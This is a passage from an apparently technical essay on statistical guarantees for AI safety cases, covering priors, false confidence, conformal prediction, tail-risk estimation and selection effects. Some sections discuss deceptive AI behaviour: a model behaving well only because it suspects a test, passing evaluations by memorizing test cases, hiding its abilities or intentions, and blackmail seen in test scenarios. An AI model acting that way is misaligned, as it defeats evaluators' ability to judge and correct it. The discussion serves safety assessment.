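The importance of doubt is clearest for the extreme claims made about aircraft. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim that a new system has at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per use. The assessor is 99 percent confident in the claim, and certain that the chance is no higher than one in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The risk on the next use is then at most

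0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Strengthening the claim to one in a trillion would change practically nothing. To lower the risk, the developer has to reduce the 1 percent doubt or show that the system would be less dangerous if the main argument failed, for example because a separate safeguard would limit the damage.

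The figure of one in 1,000 may be the hardest to defend for an AI system. Aviation has a long record of how badly its safety claims have gone wrong. If an AI developer cannot justify any limit below 1, the result is the original x + y − xy, and a 1 percent doubt means a risk of about 1 percent.

Accident-free operation reduces this risk slowly. With 80 percent confidence in a claim of one in 100,000, the worst-case risk falls to one in 10,000 only after about 1,000 uses without an accident.

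### Contested priors

Critics can object that these calculations depend on beliefs held before testing, and that people disagree widely about new kinds of AI. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.1 percent and concerned experts put it at 25 percent. Beliefs about the harm rate of a particular model may differ less, but experts have often been wrong about individual systems too. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) mentions the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was certain to destroy it.

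One response is to use many priors at once. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, call the choice of a single prior "often controversial". They start from a set of priors and report a range of posteriors for each type of task and for the model as a whole, with the task types weighted by how people use the model. Results on one type of task, such as programming in Python, also inform the estimates for related types, such as programming in C++. The method assumes that tasks are independent, which limits it to uses where each task starts in a fresh session.

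Salako and Muhammad distinguish this from their own conservative approach. A wide band shows that the conclusion is sensitive to the prior, but their approach depends only on whether the worst end of the band is acceptable. This can settle some disagreements, because reviewers don't have to agree on a prior if the system is acceptable even under the most sceptical reviewer's beliefs.

However, the method is conservative only about the parts of the prior that the assessor leaves open. It takes the stated parts as given, and they can greatly change the result. In the self-driving example, lowering the initial confidence from 90 to 10 percent multiplied the required miles by seven. If the assessor's 90 percent is too high, the result will be too optimistic, however pessimistic the rest of the prior is.

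The 2021 paper on past safe operation offers a better option for people with weak priors, which is to approve less operation at a time. If a system has run without a mishap, someone who started out 92 percent confident that it has no dangerous faults can be 95 percent confident that it will run safely for a further five times its past operation. Someone who started out only 50 percent confident can be 95 percent confident about a further fifth of its past operation. A regulator could therefore allow limited use and extend it as experience accumulates. Each approval covers less calendar time if use is growing. For a fleet that grows at a constant rate, the figure of five falls to about 1.45 in calendar time, and it would fall further for an AI product whose use grows faster.

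### False confidence

Posterior probabilities can mislead even when nobody disputes the prior. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, found an example in the methods used to predict satellite collisions. Operators estimate how far apart two satellites will be when they pass each other, and calculate the probability that they will collide. Let R be the combined radius of the satellites and S the typical error of the estimate in each direction. The calculated probability is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, and it is then

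1 − e^(−R²/(2S²)).

If S is ten times R, the calculated collision probability is at most 0.5 percent, so the operator will be at least 99.5 percent confident that the satellites will miss each other, even if they are on a collision course. Beyond a certain point, worse tracking data make the satellites look safer. A NASA team treats collision probabilities above 0.044 percent as high risk, but if S is more than about 34 times R, no data can produce a probability that high. For a combined radius of five metres, that threshold is an error of about 170 metres, and errors of hundreds of metres are normal.

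Balch and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any true value of an unknown quantity, and however high a probability one chooses, there is a false statement about the quantity that will almost always receive at least that probability. The theorem covers nearly all posteriors in common use for continuous quantities. The proof uses a tiny interval around the true value. The posterior spreads its probability over a range, so very little of it falls in this interval, and the false statement that the true value lies outside the interval receives a high probability.

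The theorem's consequences for harm rates can be trivial. If M's true harm rate is 0.5 percent, a posterior will give a high probability to the false statement that the rate is not between 0.4999 and 0.5001 percent, but no safety case depends on that statement. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) emphasizes that the theorem shows only that some affected statements exist. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) argues that not all of them are trivial, and gives an example with 25 measurements in which a standard posterior often supports a false hypothesis.

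Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, find that false confidence is most serious when the quantity of interest combines several unknowns, for example as a product or ratio. In one example, the true ratio of two averages is 10, and there are 100 noisy measurements of each. More than 80 percent of the time, the posterior gives a probability of at least 95 percent to the false statement that the ratio is outside 6 to 14. Safety cases often need such combinations, such as a harm rate multiplied by the chance that a safeguard fails.

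The claim that M's harm rate is below 1 percent is less vulnerable, but only if the prior is weak. With the uniform prior and 299 prompts, the claim reaches a posterior probability of 95 percent only after a clean test, and a model with a harm rate of 1 percent or more passes that test less than 5 percent of the time. But an assessor might be 99 percent confident in the claim beforehand and run only 50 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 2 percent gives 50 clean answers 36 percent of the time, and a clean test can only increase the assessor's confidence. So in more than a third of tests on such a model, the assessor ends up over 99 percent confident in a false claim. Conservative Bayesian inference does not prevent this, because it starts from the assessor's initial 99 percent confidence.

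Balch and colleagues conclude that analysts have to check case by case whether false confidence affects the statements they care about. For satellites, they recommend drawing a region of uncertainty around each estimated position and moving a satellite whenever the regions overlap. This limits the share of collisions that operators fail to prevent. The limit is a guarantee about the procedure, of the kind Neyman wanted, and does not give an operator the probability that two particular satellites will collide. The example is a good reason to check the error rate of any method that produces posterior probabilities, but it does not show how to judge a single case without them.

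### Belief and plausibility

*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) argues that a method can protect every hypothesis from false confidence only if it gives up precise probabilities. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends something similar for AI risk policy, though mainly because so much about the subject is unknown.

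Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at one third. But the evidence directly supports a star on only one side, so what Lohn calls Belief is one in six. The evidence rules out a star on two sides, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six. The gap between the two figures measures ignorance, which a single probability hides. An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent may have strong evidence on both sides, or almost none. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

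These questions are useful, but the answers are difficult to combine. Suppose two independent experts assess the risk of a catastrophe. One is 15 percent certain it will happen and 85 percent certain it won't, and the other is 20 percent certain it will and 80 percent certain it won't. One standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of 4.2 percent. Another, which counts disagreement between experts as ignorance, gives 32 percent. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange and varied results, and that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with ordinary probabilities, which they have practised more.

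The City engineers are closer to this position than their insistence on priors suggests. If an assessor says only that there is a 95 percent probability of a harm rate of at most 1 percent, the probability of harm on the next use could be anywhere between 0.05 and 5.95 percent. The x + y − xy formula gives only the upper end of this range, and a regulator still has to decide which end to act on. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the regulator should act on the upper end. It would then refuse a system about which nobody knows anything, because that system's Plausibility of harm is 100 percent.

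## The view that the guarantee must be made conditional

A regulator who doesn't trust anybody's prior may still want a guarantee about model M itself. Supporters of the fourth view offer one by keeping coverage as the standard but changing what they treat as random. They hold fixed what they already know, such as the model, the type of task or the data used to set up the procedure, and ask for 95 percent coverage over whatever is still random. Someone who holds the default view withdraws the 95 percent claim after finding a relevant subset, while supporters of the fourth view try to build the procedure so that coverage is right within the groups that matter.

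The developer's limit from 299 prompts already has one such guarantee, because its coverage holds for every harm rate and therefore for M. Conformal prediction, which turns a model's prediction into a set of possible answers, has a basic guarantee that holds only on average. Much of the recent theory concerns how far statisticians can strengthen that guarantee.

### Calibration scores and the threshold

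Suppose M reads patient records and estimates the right dose of a drug. A hospital wants a range around each estimate that contains the right dose for 90 percent of patients. With split conformal prediction, the most common version, the hospital

1. collects n past cases with known doses that M did not see in training (the calibration data);
2. gives each case a score, here the size of M's error in milligrams;
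3. sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the permitted error rate;
4. reports, for each new patient, M's estimate plus or minus the threshold.

With 100 cases and α at 10 percent, k is 91. If the 91st smallest error is 4 milligrams and M estimates 30 for a new patient, the range runs from 26 to 34.

The proof ranks the new patient's error together with the 100 calibration errors, from 1 for the smallest to 101 for the largest. If the cases are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any of these ranks. The range contains the right dose exactly when the new error is among the 91 smallest, which has probability 91/101, or 90.1 percent. Duchi (2025) gives the same argument in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*.

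The guarantee does not depend on how the model M works or how good it is. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration cases, so its ranges are wide. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important practical decision, because a bad score can produce sets too large to be useful even though their coverage is correct.

Such a figure averages over both new cases and calibration sets, but the hospital has only one calibration set and a doctor sees one patient at a time.

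### Coverage given the calibration data

Once the hospital has calibrated M, the true coverage is fixed but unknown, and it varies from one calibration set to another. Each calibration error has a percentile among all the errors M could make, and for independent cases these percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1. The true coverage is the percentile of the threshold, so it is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers and has the beta distribution mentioned earlier, with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

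With 100 calibration cases, true coverage has a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points; with 1,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.95 points. About 5.5 percent of calibration sets of size 100 leave true coverage below 85 percent, while with 1,000 cases this almost never happens. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a simpler formula from the beta distribution, which limits the probability of a shortfall of Δ or more to e^(−2nΔ²). For 100 cases and a shortfall of five percentage points, this limit is 61 percent, far above the exact 5.5 percent, so a hospital with little data should use the exact distribution. Duchi shows that the typical shortfall is proportional to √(α(1 − α)/n), so it is smaller for a procedure with a 99 percent target than for one with a 90 percent target.

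The hospital can also choose a higher threshold to protect itself against an unlucky calibration set. If it uses the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st, the probability that true coverage is below 90 percent drops to 2.4 percent. In other words, 97.6 percent of calibration sets would give a threshold that covers at least 90 percent of patients. Computer scientists call such guarantees "probably approximately correct", or PAC. This is closer to what a regulator wants, but part of it is still a long-run statement. The hospital cannot tell from the theorem whether its own calibration set is among the unlucky 2.4 percent.

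Full conformal prediction lacks this property, though it wastes less data because it uses all of it both to fit the model and to calibrate it. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a scoring rule for which full conformal prediction has 90 percent coverage on average, but on nearly 10 percent of training sets the prediction sets never contain the right answer. They designed the rule to fail this way, and ordinary scoring rules may behave much better. Still, a developer who relies on full conformal prediction needs a separate argument that their system is not one of the complete failures.

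### Coverage within named groups

A threshold that works for 90 percent of all patients may be far too low for children. If the hospital defines the groups in advance, it can compute a separate threshold for each one from that group's calibration cases. The ranking argument then applies within each group, because cases that are exchangeable overall are also exchangeable within each group.

Guaranteeing coverage within each group requires more data. For 95 percent coverage, a group needs at least 19 calibration cases. With 18, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest error, which does not exist, so the procedure has to report an unlimited range. A developer with 20 types of task therefore needs at least 380 cases, split evenly among them. Even then the thresholds are unreliable. With 19 cases, the threshold is the largest error, and the chance that true coverage in that group is below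 90 percent is 0.9^19, or 13.5 percent.

Groups can also overlap, as when a patient is both a child and diabetic. Duchi describes a method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès that sets the threshold with a formula based on the patient's features. They fit the formula by quantile regression, which for 95 percent coverage penalizes a threshold that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. At the best fit, about 5 percent of errors exceed the threshold within every group that has its own term in the formula. Duchi proves that a single fit on the calibration data comes close to this for the calibration set used. The possible shortfall grows with the number of terms and is largest for rare groups. No other method can do much better in the worst case.

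### Why coverage for every input is impossible

A doctor would like the 95 percent to apply to the patient in the room, with all of that patient's features. Formally, the range would have to contain the right dose with 95 percent probability given each possible input x, whatever the distribution of patients and doses. Angelopoulos and colleagues present a theorem showing that no useful procedure can do this, a result that goes back to Vladimir Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability, the procedure must include each conceivable answer y in its set with a probability of at least 95 percent, whatever the input x. For a numerical answer, the set must be infinitely long at least 95 percent of the time, so the procedure is no more useful than the 20-sided die that usually reports the full range.

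The argument works for any input x and any absurd answer y, such as a dose of a ton. It compares our world with a second world that is the same except that one case in a billion is a patient with exactly the features x, for whom the right dose is y. In that world, y is always the right answer for x, since x otherwise never occurs. The guarantee has to hold there too, so the procedure must include y among its answers for x with at least 95 percent probability. But a calibration set of 1,000 cases from the second world has at most a one in a million chance of containing an altered case. The procedure almost always gets data that could equally have come from our world, so in our world it must also include y for x with a probability of at least 95 percent minus one in a million. The amount subtracted shrinks toward zero as the altered cases are made rarer.

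Prompts are strings of text, so each one technically has a positive probability. But in practice a developer hardly ever sees the same long prompt twice, and has no calibration cases that match a new one.

The theorem assumes that the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution. If similar patients need similar doses, the hospital can learn about each patient from similar ones, and with enough data, coverage can approach 95 percent for each input. The assumption that similar inputs lead to similar outputs is a strong one for language models, which can switch between refusing and complying after a small change of wording.

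Asking for a slightly weaker guarantee does not help much. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* considers coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases, without naming the groups. As described earlier, a developer can get this by reducing the overall error rate to α × δ. The paper's main theorem is that no method can achieve the same coverage with intervals that are substantially shorter on average. To get useful intervals, the developer has to restrict which groups count. One option is to consider only groups of patients who are similar by some measure, and the paper gives a modified split conformal method for this. The intervals have to be wider when the permitted groups can have more complicated shapes.

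Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the error rate as a function of the input and limit its overall size. In their main version, they average the error rate over a neighbourhood of each input and limit the root mean square of these local rates. This limit can be achieved exactly with a finite amount of data from any distribution. If the root mean square is 5 percent, at most a quarter of the neighbourhoods can have an error rate of 10 percent or more, and at most a sixteenth a rate of 20 percent or more. This limits how unevenly the errors can fall, but one cannot tell from it which neighbourhoods have the high rates.

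### Twenty models with a thousand tasks each

The same methods can apply to models instead of patients. Suppose a developer has run 20 earlier models on 1,000 tasks each and wants to predict how often a 21st will cause harm on such tasks, before testing it. The developer has 20,000 results, but the sample size for a statement about a new model is 20, because the results come from only 20 models.

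If the 21 models are exchangeable, the developer can score each earlier model by its share of harmful results and predict that the new model's share will not exceed the highest of the 20. The chance that the new model is the worst of 21 is at most 1/21, or 4.8 percent. The developer cannot set the error level lower than this. With α at 4 percent, for example, k is 0.96 × 21 rounded up, which is 21, but there are only 20 scores.

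A cleverer rule would not avoid this problem. As in the earlier example with 60 models, if exactly one of the 21 models is disastrous, it comes last with probability 1/21. In that case, the developer sees 20 ordinary models, and any limit low enough to exclude a disaster is wrong. Running each earlier model on a million tasks would measure its harm rate more precisely, but the probability would still be 1/21. An error level of 1 percent requires at least 99 earlier models.

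The 1/21 figure is also an average over batches of 20 models. If the models are independent draws, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that no more than 14 percent of later models will exceed the limit.

Pooling the 20,000 results understates the uncertainty about how often the process produces a harmful model. Suppose 19 of the models never cause harm and one does so on every task. The pooled rate is 5 percent, and treating the results as independent gives an upper limit of 5.3 percent. But one harmful model in a sample of 20 gives an upper limit of 21.6 percent on how often the process produces one.

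Testing the new model itself removes this floor. If the model causes no harm on 1,000 independently drawn tasks, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of harm is 0.3 percent, and the 99.9 percent limit is only 0.7 percent. Evidence from earlier models is therefore most useful for harms that nobody can measure before release, but developers usually have few comparable models for those harms.

### A threshold that depends on the prompt

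*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the quantile-regression method to factual errors. A language model generates several answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the procedure keeps every answer whose score passes a threshold. The aim is to keep at least one correct answer. The threshold depends on how hard the question seems, measured in the experiment below by the average score of the sampled answers.

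Their main arithmetic test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with five answers to each grade-school word problem. The target coverage was 95 percent. They sorted the problems into five equal groups by apparent difficulty and reported coverage in the worst group.

| Rule | Overall coverage | Worst group | Average number of answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of answers for every problem | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
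| One threshold for all problems | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Learned threshold without conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| Conditional threshold | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |

A single threshold gives the right coverage overall but leaves the worst group 15 points too low, which a guarantee on average coverage allows. The conditional threshold closes more than half of this gap. But a learned threshold without the conformal correction does equally well in the worst group, so the gain there comes from adjusting for difficulty, not from the guarantee. Keeping just one answer per problem is only two points worse. The smaller sets seem to come partly from cutting off the list after the best accepted answer, since a variant that kept all accepted answers averaged 4.59 answers per set.

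The worst group's 88.5 percent is consistent with the theorem behind the method, because the theorem covers only weightings of the questions built from a constant, the difficulty score and its square, and no such weighting picks out exactly one of the five groups. Also, no threshold can help with a problem if all five sampled answers are wrong. The correction made more difference on simulated data with a 90 percent target and ten difficulty groups, where coverage in the worst group was 57.4 percent with a single threshold, 84.3 percent with a learned threshold and 88.7 percent with the conditional one.

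A developer can use this method now to reduce known weak spots, if the chosen features capture them. It does not guarantee 95 percent coverage for an individual prompt, or for a type of prompt that nobody thought to include.

### How many responses before an unsafe one

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many responses a model will give to a prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. If each response is unsafe with probability 0.1 percent, independently of the others, there is a 90 percent chance that the first 105 are all safe, so the correct 90 percent lower bound for that prompt is 106. The count is still meaningful when responses depend on one another, for example when an attacker keeps revising a prompt.

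Most prompts produce nothing unsafe within any practical number of attempts. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before some patients have died, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods. A model first predicts a bound for each prompt. Davidov and colleagues then choose some calibration prompts at random, generate up to a preset number of responses, and give more weight to the chosen prompts that were less likely to be chosen. They use the weighted error rate to adjust all the bounds to reach the target.

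The method was tested on 99,442 sentence openings from a dataset about toxic language, with about 30 million responses from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. A classifier labeled which responses were toxic. With a 90 percent target, the method stayed close to 90 percent for every budget tested. Uncalibrated predictions were too cautious, and a simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

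Davidov and colleagues warn that the 90 percent guarantee is an average over prompts and need not hold within a subgroup, so nobody can pick out the prompts with very high bounds and assume that 90 percent of those bounds are correct. This restriction is serious because a natural use of the method would be to skip safety checks on those prompts. The method also inherits any mistakes the toxicity classifier makes. For now, it is better suited to describing the risk across a stream of prompts than to declaring any one of them safe.

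### Conformal sets and binomial limits

Some engineers have used conformal prediction to certify robots and control systems by scoring each trial 1 if it was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that this does not produce a confidence interval for the failure rate. Their example has two trials, but the same point applies to the developer's 299 prompts.

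With scores of 0 and 1, the conformal set for the next answer can be {harmless} or {harmless, harmful}. Suppose the developer reports {harmless} after a clean test and the full set otherwise. The guarantee is that at least 95 percent of tests lead to a set that contains the next outcome with a probability of at least 99 percent. For a model with a harm rate of 2 percent, {harmless} contains the next outcome only 98 percent of the time, which is below the required 99 percent. But this model passes the test only 0.24 percent of the time. The guarantee still holds because the developer reports the full set in every other case, and that set always contains the outcome but is uninformative.

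Coppola and Mazo recommend the Clopper-Pearson method for safety certification, and they are right that it answers the question directly. The conformal guarantee can also serve this purpose. For any model with a harm rate above 1 percent, {harmless} covers less than the required 99 percent of answers, so the theorem implies that the developer can report it in at most 5 percent of tests. The regulator's approval rule has the same guarantee, based on the same calculation, 0.99^299. Getting an upper limit that varies with the number of harmful answers requires repeating the argument for every possible harm rate, as Clopper and Pearson did. The mistake is to choose the claimed rate after seeing the data and cite a theorem that requires choosing it beforehand.

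### Lower bounds without a confidence level

Nazeri and colleagues describe a guarantee that, unlike those discussed so far, leaves no probability that the procedure has gone wrong. A language model writes its answer in small units of text called tokens, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which anyone with access to the model can calculate exactly. If a tester finds a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million, the model's harm rate on that prompt is at least one in a million. This bound has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence level.

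Their algorithm treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. It expands the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Once the beginning of an answer counts as harmful, every continuation does too, so the algorithm can count the whole branch at once. It chooses branches by comparing the model's internal activity with the typical difference between harmful and harmless answers. If this comparison is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is lower but still correct.

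One experiment compared ordinary sampling with a tree search on a request to Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Each method could generate only 1,000 tokens. At one setting, sampling found no harmful answers, which gave a two-sided 95 percent interval of 0 to 5.2 percent for the harm rate. The tree search proved that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million. On a similar prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, the proven minimum was about 2 in 100 trillion, and the sampling interval went up to 26 percent.

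This is a statement about one particular model, and it requires no prior and no imagined repetitions. It can refute a claim that harm is impossible or rarer than one in a billion, but it cannot show that harm is rare, which is what a safety case needs. The upper limits in these experiments still come from sampling and need a confidence level.

In principle, you could get an exact upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer by adding up the probabilities of harmless complete answers and subtracting the total from 1. But each long answer is very improbable. An answer of 128 tokens, each with a probability of 90 percent, has a probability of about 1.4 in a million, so the search would have to cover an enormous number of answers. The method might work for a prompt that the model nearly always declines in one of a few short sentences.

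Both kinds of bound apply to one prompt at a time, though Nazeri and colleagues hope to extend their method to distributions of prompts. The bounds also depend on the rule for what counts as harmful, which in the explosives experiments was a short list of forbidden words.

### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

The most ambitious proposal is to estimate a model's failure rate even when no one has seen it fail. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a programme for doing this, using the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything leading to large-scale harm. Testers could run billions of projects through it without seeing a catastrophic suggestion and still not know whether the rate of such suggestions is one in a trillion or zero.

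The researchers assume they have a detector that flags catastrophic suggestions, and treat the assistant and the detector as one large neural network. A network transforms its input in a series of layers. They start with a mathematical description of the range of possible inputs, then approximate how each layer in turn would transform that whole range. The final description gives a probability that the detector flags the output. In the simplest version, they approximate each layer's activity by a bell curve in many dimensions and update only its averages and correlations.

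This could help with a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. Such a model would presumably sometimes mistake a test for real use, so its probability of a catastrophic action during testing would be tiny but higher than a harmless model's. Sampling would miss the difference, but a sufficiently sensitive estimate might detect it.

The center reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. Importance sampling draws suspicious inputs more often than they would normally occur and corrects for this afterwards. The center's methods also produce an estimate without a guaranteed margin of error, so a safety case could not use it in the same way as a confidence limit. The estimate's accuracy depends on assumptions about how parts of the network vary together. In one of the center's examples, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be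 active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. The probability of catastrophe is 10^−40 if the features are independent, but one in 100 if a single hidden cause activates them all together.

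## Whether the guarantee holds among models that pass

The guarantees just described are conditional on the model, the type of task or the calibration data, but not on the test result. But developers normally write safety cases for models that did well on their tests, so regulators mostly read limits for models that passed. The share of these limits that are true can be far below 95 percent.

### A thousand models and one test

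Suppose 1,000 models seek approval. A hundred are good, with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, and 900 are bad, with a rate of 1.01 percent. Each model answers 299 fresh prompts and passes if none of its answers is harmful. Passing gives the usual upper limit of 0.997 percent on the harm rate. A good model passes with probability 0.999^299, or 74.1 percent, and a bad one with probability 0.9899^299, or 4.8 percent. A bad model's limit is false only if the model passes, because even one harmful answer raises the limit to 1.6 percent, above the true rate. The expected numbers are:

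| | Clean test | One or more harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models at 0.1% | 74 limits, all true | 26 limits, all true |
| 900 models at 1.01% | 43 limits, all false | 857 limits, all true |

The limit is true for about 95.7 percent of all 1,000 models, so the guarantee holds overall. But it is true for only 74 of the 117 models that pass (63 percent), because all the false limits belong to models that the regulator approves.

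If the bad models have a harm rate of 2 percent instead, only about two of them pass, and the share of false limits among passing models drops to about 3 percent. The procedure still makes about 15 errors, but thirteen of them concern models that gave one harmful answer, which the regulator would not approve anyway.

The calculation is easiest in terms of odds:

odds that a passing model is bad = odds before the test × (chance that a bad model passes / chance that a good one passes).

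In the first case, the odds that a passing model's limit is false are 9 × 0.048/0.741, or 0.58, so 37 percent of passing models have false limits. This share depends on how common bad models are and how far their harm rate is above the limit. The next table gives the share for other mixes, with the good models' harm rate always at 0.1 percent.

| Share of bad models before the test | Bad models at 1.01% | Bad models at 1.5% | Bad models at 2% |
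|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 37% | 12% | 3% |
| 99% | 87% | 59% | 24% |

The 37 percent is less serious than it sounds, because a model at 1.01 percent only just exceeds the stated limit of 0.997 percent, and the average harm rate of the 117 passing models is about 0.44 percent. Errors are both common and large only when nearly all models in the population are bad, as in the lower right corner of the table. A regulator might face such a population when a new type of model has a defect that developers don't yet know how to remove.

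In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) report a real case of the same pattern. Their system analyzes video of gallbladder operations and either confirms that the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to start clipping or prompts the surgeon to check again. They chose its threshold so that, with high probability, it confirms at most 10 percent of the videos that an expert panel judged insufficient. Yet in a test on 300 videos, about half of the videos it confirmed were insufficient. The guarantee allows this because insufficient videos are so common, making up 495 of the 700 videos used in development. With that mix, a rule that confirmed 10 percent of the sufficient videos and only 4 percent of the insufficient ones would confirm about 20 of each.

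Wrong confirmations can also exceed the limit in borderline cases. In about a quarter of the development videos judged insufficient, one of the three experts had disagreed with the verdict. A standard rule, which limits wrong confirmations to 10 percent only on average, wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos in the test. The stricter rule, which also limits wrong confirmations among disputed videos, wrongly confirmed 2 of them. However, it confirmed only 10 percent of the sufficient videos in time, compared with 35 percent under the standard rule.

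### Why the 63 percent needs a population

The 63 percent describes the mix of 1,000 models, not any one of them. A clean test always gives a limit of 0.997 percent, which is true for any model with a harm rate at or below it, such as one at 0.1 percent, and false for any model above it, such as one at 1.01 percent. For a single model, coverage given a clean test is therefore either 1 or 0. Getting a number in between requires averaging over models, and so knowing how common each kind is.

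For the same reason, clean tests are not a relevant subset. Paula would lose money by betting against Peter's limit after each clean test if all the models were good. But if she knew the mix in the example, she would make an average of 32 cents per bet (0.95 − 0.63). A procedure can therefore meet the default view's standard and still mislead a regulator about the models that pass.

A regulator who holds the default view could reply that 63 percent should replace the 95 percent as soon as someone knows the mix. That is reasonable, but the regulator is then using the mix as a prior. When nobody knows the mix, a Bayesian assessor has to supply a prior, perhaps with the conservative methods described earlier. Neyman's approval rule doesn't need one because it guarantees only that few bad models will pass, which leaves open what share of the passing models are bad.

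### Testing versions until one passes

A single developer can produce the same effect. Training yields many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the developer chooses which one to submit. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a harm rate of 1.01 percent, and the developer tests them one after another, each with fresh prompts, until one passes. The chance that one does is

1 − (1 − 0.048)^20 ≈ 63 percent.

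(It is a coincidence that this is again 63 percent.) The developer then submits a model that has a clean record but a false limit. The 5 percent holds for each test but not for the whole series, as with repeated submissions of one model.

If the developer reports all 20 attempts, a reviewer can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error of 5 percent by 20, leaving 0.25 percent for each attempt. To support the claim of a harm rate below 1 percent, each checkpoint then has to pass 597 prompts instead of 299. The chance that any of the 20 bad checkpoints passes falls to about 4.6 percent.

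The 63 percent figure also assumes that the 20 results are independent. Checkpoints from one training run often succeed and fail on the same prompts. If the developer used one fixed set of prompts and the checkpoints behaved almost identically on it, the chance that at least one passes would stay close to 4.8 percent. However, reusing a fixed set creates a different problem, because the developer can learn from the failures and train them away.

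### Training against the evaluations

In 2025, a pseudonymous critic made this objection to the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of those models. According to the critic, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many checkpoints, used the results to guide further training, and seemed to stop when enough of them came out well. Any model released this way will pass most of the tests because training continues until it does, so passing is no longer clear evidence that the model is safe.

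The critic described three ways a bad model could pass. It could recognize that it is being tested and behave well in order to be released. It could have in effect memorized the test cases as situations in which to behave, and still misbehave elsewhere. Or it could pass by luck, while related checkpoints often fail similar tests. The calculation with 20 checkpoints covers only luck. Correcting for the number of attempts doesn't help with the first two cases, because those models would pass any number of prompts of the same kind.

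The critic wanted Anthropic to keep some evaluations out of the process and run them only on the final checkpoint. But the critic recognized that a developer whose model fails the final test will presumably try to fix the model and test it again, which makes the test part of the process.

Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment replied that it was not a safety case. They thought the model was safe to release mainly because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. They also disputed the description of the process, saying that most of the assessment had relied on people and programs searching for bad behaviour rather than on fixed sets of prompts. They had not specifically tried to fix some of the behaviours they found, such as blackmail in test scenarios. When they had used one evaluation heavily in training, they gave more weight to others. One of them added that a deceptive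 model would probably have shown signs of deception earlier in training.

The staff conceded, though, that they had not kept training and testing strictly separate. One of them accepted that training until the best available search finds nothing more has many of the same problems as training on a fixed test, although they appear later. The same person agreed that the methods would not be enough for future models able to hide their abilities or intentions. That assessment seems right. The reply shows that the critic overstated how closely Anthropic had trained against its tests, but a developer who did train that closely could not use the results in a safety case as if they came from a first attempt. It is hard to calculate how much weaker the evidence becomes, because nobody has a probability model for months of adjustments by a team of engineers.

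### Limits that allow for selection

Statisticians have studied the simpler kinds of selection in detail. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) review methods for quantities that a researcher picks because the data make them look interesting. They show that ordinary confidence intervals can fail badly when a researcher measures many candidates and reports only the one with the highest score. In a simulation of equally good candidates, the usual 90 percent interval for the winner contained its true value less than 1 percent of the time. When one candidate was far better than the rest, coverage was close to 89 percent, because luck played little part in the choice.

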